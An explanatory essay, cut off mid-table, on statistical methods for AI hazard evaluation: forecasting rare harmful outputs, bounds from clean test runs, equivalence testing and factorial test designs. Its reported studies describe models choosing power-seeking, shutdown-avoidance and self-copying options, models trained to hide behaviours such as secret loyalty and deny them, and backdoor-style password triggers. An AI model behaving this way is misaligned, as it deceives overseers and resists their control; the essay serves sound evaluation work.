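An evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 test queries can sometimes still learn something about the next 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that queries which never produced a harmful answer still differ in how close they came to producing one.

They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, and the highest value tends to rise as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a regular pattern for this rise. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n reaches, then for large n

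−log(−log Q(n)) = α + β log n

This is a straight line when plotted against log n. Jones and colleagues fit α and β to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend the line.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the highest probability is 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. The number of zeros has fallen from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it will keep falling to two thirds of its previous value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

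| Queries | Number of zeros | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The evaluator has probably never seen a harmful answer, but can still predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce one about once in every 60 attempts.

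To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would respond to each query with one particular harmful sentence. Then they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution and fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

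| Forecast of the worst query | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The fitted line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, its forecasts depend heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set.

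One fixed sentence is also a narrow definition of harm, since a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues later used estimates of the chance of any harmful answer in the same kind of forecast, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new queries.

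The method also worked for misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no tested prompt had yet made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is the harder and more useful case to forecast, the average error was 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the log-normal method.

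A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 test queries to forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### Where extrapolation stops

All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They studied a change in the number of queries, not in their kind, and they warn that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new settings. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the method to agents other than language models. For training, it randomly splits each set of tasks into a small part to forecast from and a large part that stands in for deployment, so both parts come from the same distribution.

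The assumption matters because a forecast is calculated from the test records, and the invented tests produce the same records for the harmful agent and the harmless one. The agents' rates of harm in deployment are 4% and 0%, so any forecast from those records will be off by at least two percentage points for one of them.

Extrapolation can fail even when ε is above zero. The proof with two models still applies, because if the sample contains no exposure and the models behave identically without one, no calculation can tell them apart. Jones and colleagues could predict the danger because risk rose gradually from one query to the next, and the best of the failed queries indicated what a better one would do. There may be no such evidence when a model misbehaves only on an exact password.

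| Condition | More runs from the same distribution | Extrapolation from a small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, and risk rises gradually towards it | will find it eventually | can work |
| Rare, and risk jumps when it holds | will find it eventually | fails if the sample has no exposure |
| Absent from the test distribution | never find it | fails |

More elaborate estimation methods have the same limit. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for prompts that make a model write at enormous length or repeat itself. They start from random prompts, keep those that produced the worst results, search for others near them and repeat. To estimate the chance of extreme behaviour, they multiply the shares kept at each round by the share of final prompts that produce it. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth and 30% of the final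 prompts produce extreme behaviour, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated the prompts by an artificial recipe, and the estimates changed substantially when they changed the recipe. They say the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

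Importance sampling requires that every outcome possible under the distribution of interest is also possible under the distribution that supplies the samples. Suppose customers of the invented agent have the network on in 1 in 10,000 runs, and an evaluator makes 500 test runs with it on and 500 with it off. Each run with the network on gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 40 of those runs do harm, importance sampling correctly estimates the rate in deployment as 40 × 0.0002/1,000, or 8 in a million. If the evaluator never switches the network on, the weight would be 0.0001/0, which is undefined, and there are no runs to apply it to.

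Angell and colleagues can meet the requirement because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every next word, so even a very unlikely answer can be sampled. But a condition in a test setting can have a probability of exactly zero, as a live connection does in a harness that keeps the network off.

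## Telling a negligible factor from an unexercised one

In the tests of the invented agent, the zero for language was based on 500 runs in each language, but no comparison was made to support the zero for network access. To find out what a zero means, an evaluator can ask six questions in order, because the later ones matter only if the earlier ones have good answers.

| Question | Verdict it can lead to |
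|---|---|
| Did the factor take each relevant value, and how often? | unexercised |
| Did the change reach the model? | unexercised |
| Would the scoring have registered the harm? | not measurable by this test |
| Is the upper bound on the effect below the smallest effect of concern? | too few exposures |
| Could another factor mask or cancel the effect? | masked or cancelled |
| Over which values of the other factors does the answer hold? | negligible within a stated range |

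The smallest effect of concern is the smallest change in risk that would alter a decision, and evaluators need to set it before they see the results. A factor counts as negligible only if it passes the first five questions. The answer to the sixth is the range within which that conclusion holds.

The fifth question needs restraint, because anyone can imagine another factor that might be hiding an effect. An evaluator should call an effect masked only for a specific reason, such as a filter that blocked dangerous requests in every run. For vaguer doubts, it is better to state a narrow range.

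### Whether the factor changed and the change reached the model

Evaluators need to count exposures separately for each value of a factor. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. It gave no unsafe answers in English but gave some in each of the other five languages tested (Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog). The exact rates are uncertain because software did the translation and another model judged the answers, with no check on the judge's errors. Still, the absence of unsafe answers in English did not predict the results in the other languages.

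A comparison also needs enough data on both sides under matching conditions. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated a decision-making system with 24 components under three levels of demand, which made 72 combinations. They split the data for each combination into 15 parts and scored the combination only if at least 14 of those parts each had enough activity in both the reference data and the data under test. Seventeen combinations failed because the system rarely used the component, and one more failed a second check. Zhu and Chang recorded these 18 as abstentions and used "not detected" only for the remaining 54, which had enough data to compare.

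An evaluation can also vary a factor in name without changing much for the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffolding. One of these, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, here a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. Of 14,441 ReAct records with the relevant data, only 3,517 contained a tool call. The model was called again only if it had used a tool, so in the other three quarters it simply answered once, with a different prompt.

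Those records show how the model behaves when it has tools available. If it has a dangerous tool and doesn't use it, that is useful evidence about its tendencies on those tasks. But the records contain no evidence about what the model does after a tool returns a result, so tool use was unexercised for that purpose. If a bug had kept the tools from the model, the records would not show how it behaves with tools available either.

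### Whether the test would have registered the harm

One of Gringras's tests also could not measure what it was meant to. In trials of some ready-made agent frameworks, a missing formatting step produced an apparent score of 0% for epistemic humility, roughly a model's willingness to admit what it doesn't know. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers next to their scores. A score of zero for harm could come from the same sort of mistake, and fewer people might investigate it because they would welcome the result.

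A positive control is a test case with a known hazard, included to check that the evaluation would register one. Drug trials have long needed a similar check, because when a new drug does about as well as an established one, both may work, or the trial may have been too poor to show that either did. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trial design, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), such a result is evidence of the new drug's effectiveness only if the trial could have told effective treatments from ineffective ones.

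In the network example, the testers could keep the network off and run a second agent built to delete files whenever it can. If the scoring flags this agent, the 1,000 clean runs are evidence about the first agent. If it doesn't, the test can't register this harm, so the clean runs aren't evidence about the first agent and the right verdict for language is "not measurable by this test".

A test that passes a control once may still miss a milder or rarer version of the hazard. Zhu and Chang planted faults of different sizes in their simulated components and counted how many their method detected. They chose the faulty parts of each component either evenly at random or with a preference for busy parts.

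| Share of the component's activity affected | Detected out of 54, chosen evenly | Detected out of 54, busy parts preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 17 | 13 |
| 50% | 37 | 35 |
| 75% | 52 | 49 |
| 95% | 54 | 54 |

If this method finds no fault, that is good evidence against a fault that affects nearly everything a component does, but no evidence against one that affects 15% of it. The amount of activity that passed through the altered part also predicted detection better than the size of the alteration. The equivalent in an agent evaluation would be to count how often the agent encountered the changed condition, rather than judge the change by how large it looked in the settings.

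In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built positive controls for the harder task of finding a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess it when asked. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of these guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied prompts for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

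An auditor with a 35.5% success rate misses the behaviour about two times in three. The test conditions were also generous, because the auditor knew there was something to find and needed only one correct guess in ten. However, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

Averages like these also hide large differences between hazards. With ordinary chat access, the investigator found an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing tool called Petri, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37. A positive control for one hazard is therefore weak evidence of how well the same audit would detect another. The best tools also helped much more when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model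 on documents describing it than when they had trained the model on examples of it.

Evaluators also need to know how often a test flags safe models. Kaur imagines a red-teaming procedure that produces harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it produces no harm from a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth (0.1/0.9) of what they were. If the procedure also produced harm from 85% of safe models, a clean result would only reduce the odds to two thirds (0.1/0.15) of what they were. If the rate were 90% for both, a clean result would leave the odds unchanged. So evaluators should pair a control known to have the hazard with one known to lack it.

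### How much harm a clean record can rule out

Suppose the test works and n independent runs under some condition all come out clean. The exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the highest rate p at which such a record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is about 3/n. Kaur credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). With no runs, a clean record is certain whatever the rate, so the bound is 100%.

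| Condition in the network example | Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English, network off | 500 | 0.6% |
| French, network off | 500 | 0.6% |
| Network on, as tested | 0 | 100% |
| Network on, if the testers had made 10 runs | 10 | 26% |
| Network on, if they had made 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Network on, if they had made 299 | 299 | 1% |

The bound for each language also limits the difference between them. If English were at least 0.6 percentage points more dangerous than French, the rate in English would be at least 0.6%, and 500 clean English runs would happen at most about 5% of the time. The same argument works with the languages swapped. The effect of language with the network off is therefore probably smaller than 0.6 points in either direction, but the effect of the network could be as large as 100 points.

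Whether 0.6 points is small enough depends on the harm. If the developer decided beforehand that only a rise of one point or more would change the decision to release, language counts as negligible. But a rise of 0.6 points would mean 6,000 more harmful runs in a million, which nobody would accept if the harm were serious. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs, none of them harmful.

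A clean record also does little to distinguish between two low harm rates. Kaur calculates that if a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean record on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. An evaluator who started with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 43%.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent. Zhu and Chang checked how often their method raised a false alarm about a healthy component, and it raised none in 54 combinations of component and demand. But these combinations involved only 20 components, and the same component might behave similarly at each level of demand, so they used 20 as the sample size. This raised the upper bound on the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 13.9%, which was still below the 20% limit they had set in advance. Similarly, if the 500 English runs were 50 prompts repeated ten times each,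 a cautious evaluator would use n = 50 and report a bound of 5.8%.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

When both conditions produce some harm, evaluators usually compare them with a significance test. The resulting p-value measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the factor had no effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. People often report any other result as "no effect", which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A difference may be non-significant because it is tiny or because the study was too small to detect it.

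Suppose the testers run the invented agent 36 times with the network off and 36 times with it on. They see no harmful runs with it off and three with it on, about what an 8% rate would produce. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.24. A report could truthfully say that network access had no significant effect on harm, although the testers had seen the agent do harm three times. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate with the network on would be about 20%.

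No test can show that an effect is exactly zero. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, that would take measuring the entire population and finding no difference at all. Evaluators can instead test whether the effect is too small to matter. Equivalence testing does this by turning the usual question round, so that the data have to disprove a large effect. The standard version, called two one-sided tests, works as follows:

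1. Fix a margin δ, the smallest effect of concern, before seeing the results.
2. Test the hypothesis that the effect is +δ or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that the effect is −δ or less.
4. If the data reject both, each at the 5% level, conclude that the effect lies between −δ and +δ.

This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within the margin. The argument about English and French above was an equivalence test of this kind, applied to counts of zero.

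Combined with an ordinary significance test, it gives four possible results.

| | Shown to be within the margin | Not shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | real but negligible | real and possibly important |
| No significant difference | negligible | inconclusive |

Tomek and colleagues illustrate the bottom row with heart rates. Two small groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data were inconclusive because they could not rule out a difference of 3 beats per minute. With many more measurements and a similarly small difference, the groups counted as equivalent.

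Gringras's ReAct result belongs in the top left. ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant, but its 90% interval, −1.19 to −0.30, was well inside the 2-point margin Gringras had registered before collecting data. The effect is negligible only relative to that margin. Gringras calculates that it still means about one extra unsafe answer for every 133 queries, which might matter to a company with millions of users.

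### Choosing the smallest effect of concern

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the equivalence margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, researchers could choose a margin that gives the result they want. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalyses experiments on how jurors judge evidence, two of which found no significant effect of a source's authority. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the first passed an equivalence test and the second narrowly failed (p = 0.051). Both would have passed at 0.25, and neither would have passed at 0.10.

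Other fields have ways to choose the smallest effect that matters. Researchers who study lower back pain may use a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, because that is about where patients start to say they feel slightly better. Drug regulators treat two versions of a medicine as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their levels in the body falls between 0.80 and 1.25. For a hazard evaluation, the most useful question Tomek and colleagues suggest is probably what result would lead someone to act differently, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or removing a tool.

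Evaluators who can't agree on a margin can report the smallest one that the data support, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, that study could have found effects far too small to matter statistically significant. Its solution was to run the equivalence test backwards:

smallest supported margin = (estimate − chance level) + z × standard error

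Here z is about 1.64 for a test at the 5% level. Readers can compare the result with whatever margin they think is right, which is fairer to those who disagree with the evaluator. Somebody still has to decide before release how much risk is acceptable, preferably without having seen the result.

### Averages and paths that cancel

Large effects in opposite directions can average out to almost nothing. Another of Gringras's scaffolds, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it changed the average score by only 0.4 points, which was not significant. But Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options from the separate parts, so these changes may partly reflect the question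 format rather than the models' sycophancy.

Equivalence testing gives only partial protection. The average effect of map-reduce on sycophancy did not pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, so a careful reader would have called it inconclusive. The average effect of ReAct over all benchmarks did pass, even though the estimates for single models ranged from −2.8 points for Mistral Large 2 to +2.4 for Llama 4. Some of that spread is noise, but passing on average doesn't show that the effect on every model was within the margin.

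Effects can also cancel within a single run. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) illustrates this with a constructed four-step chain in which each action is 0 or 1.

- Step 0 is random and affects nothing.
- Step 1 is random and stands for retrieving information. This is the decisive step.
- Step 2 is random and affects nothing.
- Step 3 executes the decision. It copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

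The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, where a₁ and a₃ are the actions at steps 1 and 3. The retrieval therefore affects the outcome both directly and through step 3.

To measure a step's effect in a given run, Mahale redraws that step's action, replays the later steps with the original random numbers, and compares the average outcome with the original outcome. Because the random numbers are fixed, if step 3 copied the retrieved value in the original run, it will copy the new value, and if it reversed the retrieved value, it will reverse the new one.

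| What step 3 does | Retrieval (a₁) | Step 3 (a₃) | Outcome (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reverses | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| reverses | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If step 3 copies and the original outcome was 1, redrawing the retrieval gives 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The average is 0.5, so the effect is −0.5. If step 3 reverses, the outcome is 0.5 regardless of the retrieval, and the measured effect is exactly zero. This happens on about one run in ten.

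The retrieval still matters on those runs. Suppose the retrieval was 1 and step 3 was 0. Holding step 3 at 0 while redrawing the retrieval gives outcomes of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, compared with 0.5 originally. The direct effect therefore has size 0.25, but the path through step 3 cancels it, so the replay gives zero however many times it is repeated.

Giving the later steps fresh random numbers doesn't help. Mahale proves that step 0, which affects nothing, then has the same measured effect as the retrieval on every run, because redrawing step 0 also lets the retrieval change. So we can't use a zero from this method to identify the harmless step either.

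The reversal occurred in 18 of 300 simulated runs, and the retrieval's total effect was zero in all 18. But exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, and it never occurred when Mahale tried five other weights. Partial cancellation requires less of a coincidence. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total effect on a reversed run is 0.1, half the direct effect, and could easily fall below a threshold of concern. Mahale gives a plausible case from real systems, in which a retrieved document supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag.

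The problem is most serious for someone investigating a single incident. An evaluator with many runs would see a large effect on the other nine in ten, as long as they looked at the sizes of the effects and ignored the signs. If they kept the signs, effects of −0.5 and +0.5 from different runs would also cancel.

### A step that never changes

Mahale's chain can also produce a zero without any cancellation. If step 3 always copies the retrieval, redrawing its action never changes it, so its effect is zero on every measure even though it contributes half of the outcome. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting each step's effect alongside how often the step changed. An agent that always chooses the same action would produce the same zero under this method. The evaluator would have to force a different action to learn what the usual one does.

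This case is classed as "unexercised", even though the evaluator may have run thousands of replays. The retrieval on a reversed run is classed as "masked or cancelled". Both produce zeros that look the same as those for steps 0 and 2, which really do nothing.

Mahale's paper is a single-author draft, and its chain is synthetic. It proves that these zeros are possible, but Mahale doesn't know how often they occur in real agents and has not run the live-system experiment the paper proposes. Replaying a real model is also harder than replaying a chain of four numbers. In a test Mahale cites, a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even at temperature zero. He therefore proposes replaying runs with nothing changed to measure how much the outcome varies, and disregarding any effect smaller than that.

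### Verdicts for the network example

Suppose the smallest effect the developer cares about is a rise of one percentage point, and the file-deleting control agent triggered the scoring with the network off. The table below gives the resulting verdicts, and its last four rows describe tests the developer could have run.

| Factor and evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Language, network off: 500 clean runs in each | negligible within a stated range (effect below 0.6 points with the network off) |
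| Language, network on: no runs | unexercised |
| Network access: no runs with it on | unexercised |
| Network access: 10 or 36 clean runs with it on | too few exposures |
| Network access: 299 clean runs with it on | negligible for the kinds of run included |
| Network access: on, with a filter that stops every risky request | masked or cancelled |
| Network access: on, with scoring that can't see network activity | not measurable by this test |

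The verdict on language holds only with the network off, because the variant agent that does harm only in English with the network on would also have passed. The verdict itself has to include that condition, because readers of a summary that just lists language as "negligible" may apply it to the product customers will use.

The same caution applies to the 299 runs. They would leave French with the network on untested if they were all in English, and would provide no evidence about long runs if they were all short. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible as factors are added, so evaluators need a design that covers the important combinations.

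### A similar standard for the opposite purpose

In *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in supply-chain planning. When a company adds several features to its planning software and costs fall, they ask what the company would have to observe before crediting any one feature. They give four stages of evidence and apply them to a control that limits how quickly orders can change.

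| Stage | What must be observed | Result for the control |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | the feature is in the system | present |
| Opportunity | it has occasion to act | in use in 16.9% of 681 comparisons |
| Change | it alters the plan | altered 15 of 681 plans |
| Consequence | the alteration affects the outcome | no average benefit |

The whole package reduced costs on average, but nearly all of the reduction came from another feature, which combined several forecasts. Someone who checked only whether the control was present and whether costs fell would have given the control too much credit.

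Xu and colleagues also tested whether reasoning could replace running the planner. They took 599 cases in which a limit on switching between forecasting models should have made no difference, because the plan made without the limit already satisfied it. When they ran the planner with the limit, it followed a different internal path in 19 cases. This is a modest result, because the final plans did not necessarily differ, but it is a reason for evaluators to make at least a few runs before leaving out a factor they expect to be irrelevant.

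The standard has a category for unresolved evidence, which covers insufficient exposure, the lack of a proper comparison, and imprecise results. In a hazard evaluation, it helps to separate these because they call for different remedies. Evaluators need to add a run with the missing value if a factor was never exercised, or repeat the existing runs if it was exercised too few times. The four stages also don't include a positive control. This omission matters more when the outcome is a harm that a scoring rule might miss than when it is a cost that the company can read from its accounts.

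Features and hazards differ most in how evaluators should treat them by default. Xu and colleagues give no credit to a feature that had no opportunity to act, and recommend keeping the simpler system if a feature changes nothing. That is sensible when deciding whether a feature is worth adding. If evaluators treated hazards the same way, they would drop a condition that never had an opportunity to cause harm in the tests, even though it is one of the conditions that most need another test.

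## Choosing which factors to vary and stating which were not

A few dozen runs would have exposed the hypothetical agent's hazard if evaluators had included network access among the factors to vary. Evaluators have to list these factors before they can choose a test design and decide which combinations to run.

### Where candidate factors come from

A threat model describes how harm could come about, and anything the harm would require is a candidate factor. For example, an agent can delete a customer's records only if it has a tool that deletes files, and it might do so because an outsider told it to in a message. The evaluator therefore lists both the tool and messages from outsiders as candidate factors.

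*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, began with a more theoretical threat model based on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will often want the same means, such as staying in operation. The researchers therefore varied factors such as whether the model faces replacement. They also varied factors unrelated to the thesis, including the date and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning. One tag name containing the word "scratchpad", which is common in alignment tests, had a small effect on the most capable models, though a threat model would probably not have suggested testing it.

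Some factors worth varying look harmless until an incident occurs. After its July 2026 cyber evaluation, UK AISI named open internet access, a task that seemed unsolvable and the lack of a specific instruction among the contributing factors. Evaluators can vary all three.

The most mechanical way to choose factors is to compare the harness's settings with the product's line by line. Every setting that differs is a candidate to vary. This would have caught the difference in network access, and it takes no insight into how the model might fail.

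For the invented agent, these methods might produce ten factors with two values each.

| | Factor | Value 0 | Value 1 | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Network access | off | on | product settings |
| B | Run length | short | long | incident |
| C | Human approval of each action | not required | required | product settings |
| D | Language | English | French | product settings |
| E | Tool that deletes files | absent | present | threat model |
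| F | Messages from outsiders | none | some | threat model |
| G | Task | solvable | unsolvable | incident |
| H | Reasoning effort | low | high | incident |
| I | Instruction to stay within scope | absent | present | incident |
| J | Filter on dangerous requests | on | off | threat model |

Carmakers have to make similar lists. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. Specialists list everything that might affect each component. They take a realistic range for each factor from the definition of where the car may drive, and revise any experiment that combines impossible conditions, such as rain in a tunnel. When in doubt, they keep a factor or run more experiments.

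They also keep a weak factor if it affects several components, because it could make the backups fail at the same time. Similarly, rain shortens the distance at which a car's sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so treating sensing and braking as unrelated would understate the risk.

### One factor at a time

A configuration assigns one value to each factor. The simplest design starts with a baseline configuration and changes one factor from that baseline in each new configuration, so ten factors need only 11 configurations. This design would have exposed the original invented agent. But it tests each factor only with all the others at their baseline values, so it can miss any effect that another factor's baseline value masks.

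Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects another car. The four factors are the other car's sideways position, its angle, the speed of the sensor's own car, and rain. They first change one factor at a time, with 20 runs for each of the five configurations, and find no significant effect of angle in the 100 runs. They then simulate all 16 combinations six times each, and find in these 96 runs that angle matters and that its effect depends on speed.

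The data come from a known formula, so it is possible to see what went wrong:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Here y is the detection distance, x₁ is the sideways position, x₂ is the angle and x₃ is the speed. Each x is −1 at its low value and +1 at its high value. Rain doesn't appear because it has no effect. At low speed, the two terms that contain the angle become −2x₂ and +2x₂, which cancel exactly. The table gives the average distance when the sideways position is also at its low value. (The units are artificial, which is why a distance can be negative.)

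| | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Other car straight | −1 | 9 |
| Other car at an angle | −1 | 1 |

The one-at-a-time design changed the angle only at low speed, so it compared only the two figures in the left-hand column. More runs of the same five configurations would have made the estimate of zero more precise but no more useful.

The design with all 16 combinations is also more efficient. Each factor is at its high value in half of the runs, so every comparison uses 48 runs against 48, while the one-at-a-time design compares 20 against 20. As a result, the confidence intervals were about a third narrower, despite slightly fewer runs in total.

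### All the combinations, or a fraction of them

A full factorial design includes every combination of factor values. Ten factors with two values each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Running each combination the 36 times needed to catch the invented agent's harm would take 36,864 runs.

Most hazards probably don't depend on all ten factors, so one run of each combination may be enough to find them. Any two particular values of different factors would appear together in 256 of the 1,024 runs, and any three in 128. If the agent did harm in 8% of runs with three particular values, the chance of missing it would be 0.92¹²⁸, or about 1 in 43,000. The chance would rise to 7% if the harm required five particular values, which only 32 runs would have, and to 92% if it required all ten, which only one run would have.

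A fractional factorial tests a balanced selection of the combinations, so some effects cannot be separated from others. For example, an evaluator might vary network access, run length and whether approval is required, and test half of the eight combinations. Suppose the agent does harm in 8% of long runs with the network on, with or without the approval requirement.

| Network (A) | Long run (B) | Approval required (C) | Rate of harm |
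|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8% |

The rate of harm averages 4% in the two configurations that require approval and 0% in the two that don't. The evaluator would estimate that requiring approval raises the rate by four percentage points, when it actually has no effect. In these four configurations, approval is required exactly when network access and run length have the same value (both 0 or both 1), so its effect can't be separated from the joint effect of the other two. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Network access and run length are each aliased in the same way with the combination of the other two factors. All three factors get an estimate of four points, and the data don't show which two are responsible.

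Larger fractions confuse fewer effects. The next table compares standard designs for ten factors.

| Design | Configurations | What the results can separate |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 11 | the effect of each factor at the baseline only |
| Small fraction | 16 | single factors from each other, but not from pairs |
| Medium fraction | 32 | single factors from pairs, but not every pair from every other |
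| Large fraction | 128 | all single factors and pairs, if larger combinations have negligible effects |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | every effect |

Evaluators who test only a fraction of the combinations have to assume that interactions among many factors matter little. Werling and colleagues defend this with the "sparsity of effects" principle, which holds that a few factors and simple interactions drive most systems. That is a reasonable starting point for a sensor but a riskier one for latent hazards, since some of the known examples depend on several conditions at once. The models that claimed to be Hitler, for instance, did so only with a suitable system prompt and a particular answer format. Fractional designs are therefore better for ranking broad influences than for showing that a factor has no part in a rare hazard.

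### Covering every pair with six configurations

An evaluator who only wants to know whether harm occurs somewhere, and can look for its cause later, can use a covering array. This is a set of configurations in which, for every two factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. Ten factors with two values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values. Six configurations can cover all 180 combinations.

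| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After the first configuration, each factor has the value 1 in exactly two of the other five, and no two factors share the same two. This is enough to cover every pair:

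1. Both factors are 1 in configuration 1.
2. Each factor is 1 somewhere that the other is 0, because their two configurations differ.
3. Together they are 1 in at most four of the last five configurations, so both are 0 in at least one.

Six configurations do not mean six runs. With 36 runs of each, they take 216.

The six configurations cover only 660 of the 960 possible combinations of three values among ten factors. The smallest example of such a gap has three factors and the runs 001, 010, 100 and 111, the same four as in the fractional design above. These runs cover every pair of values but omit 110. In the table of six configurations, the columns for A, B and C also never contain 110, which stands for a long run with the network on and no approval. An agent that did harm only under those conditions would pass all 216 runs. The same missing combination gave every factor a realised influence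 of zero in an earlier example.

A stronger array can close this gap. The Plackett–Burman design with twelve configurations, from a family that Werling and colleagues list among their options, covers every combination of values for any three of up to eleven two-valued factors. Running each configuration 36 times takes 432 runs. But twelve configurations can't cover all 16 combinations of any four factors.

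Evaluators can also draw a new random value for every factor in every run. The table compares this method with the six configurations, assuming a hazard that causes harm in 8% of runs once its conditions hold.

| How an evaluator spends 216 runs | Chance of missing a hazard that needs two values | Chance of missing one that needs three |
|---|---|---|
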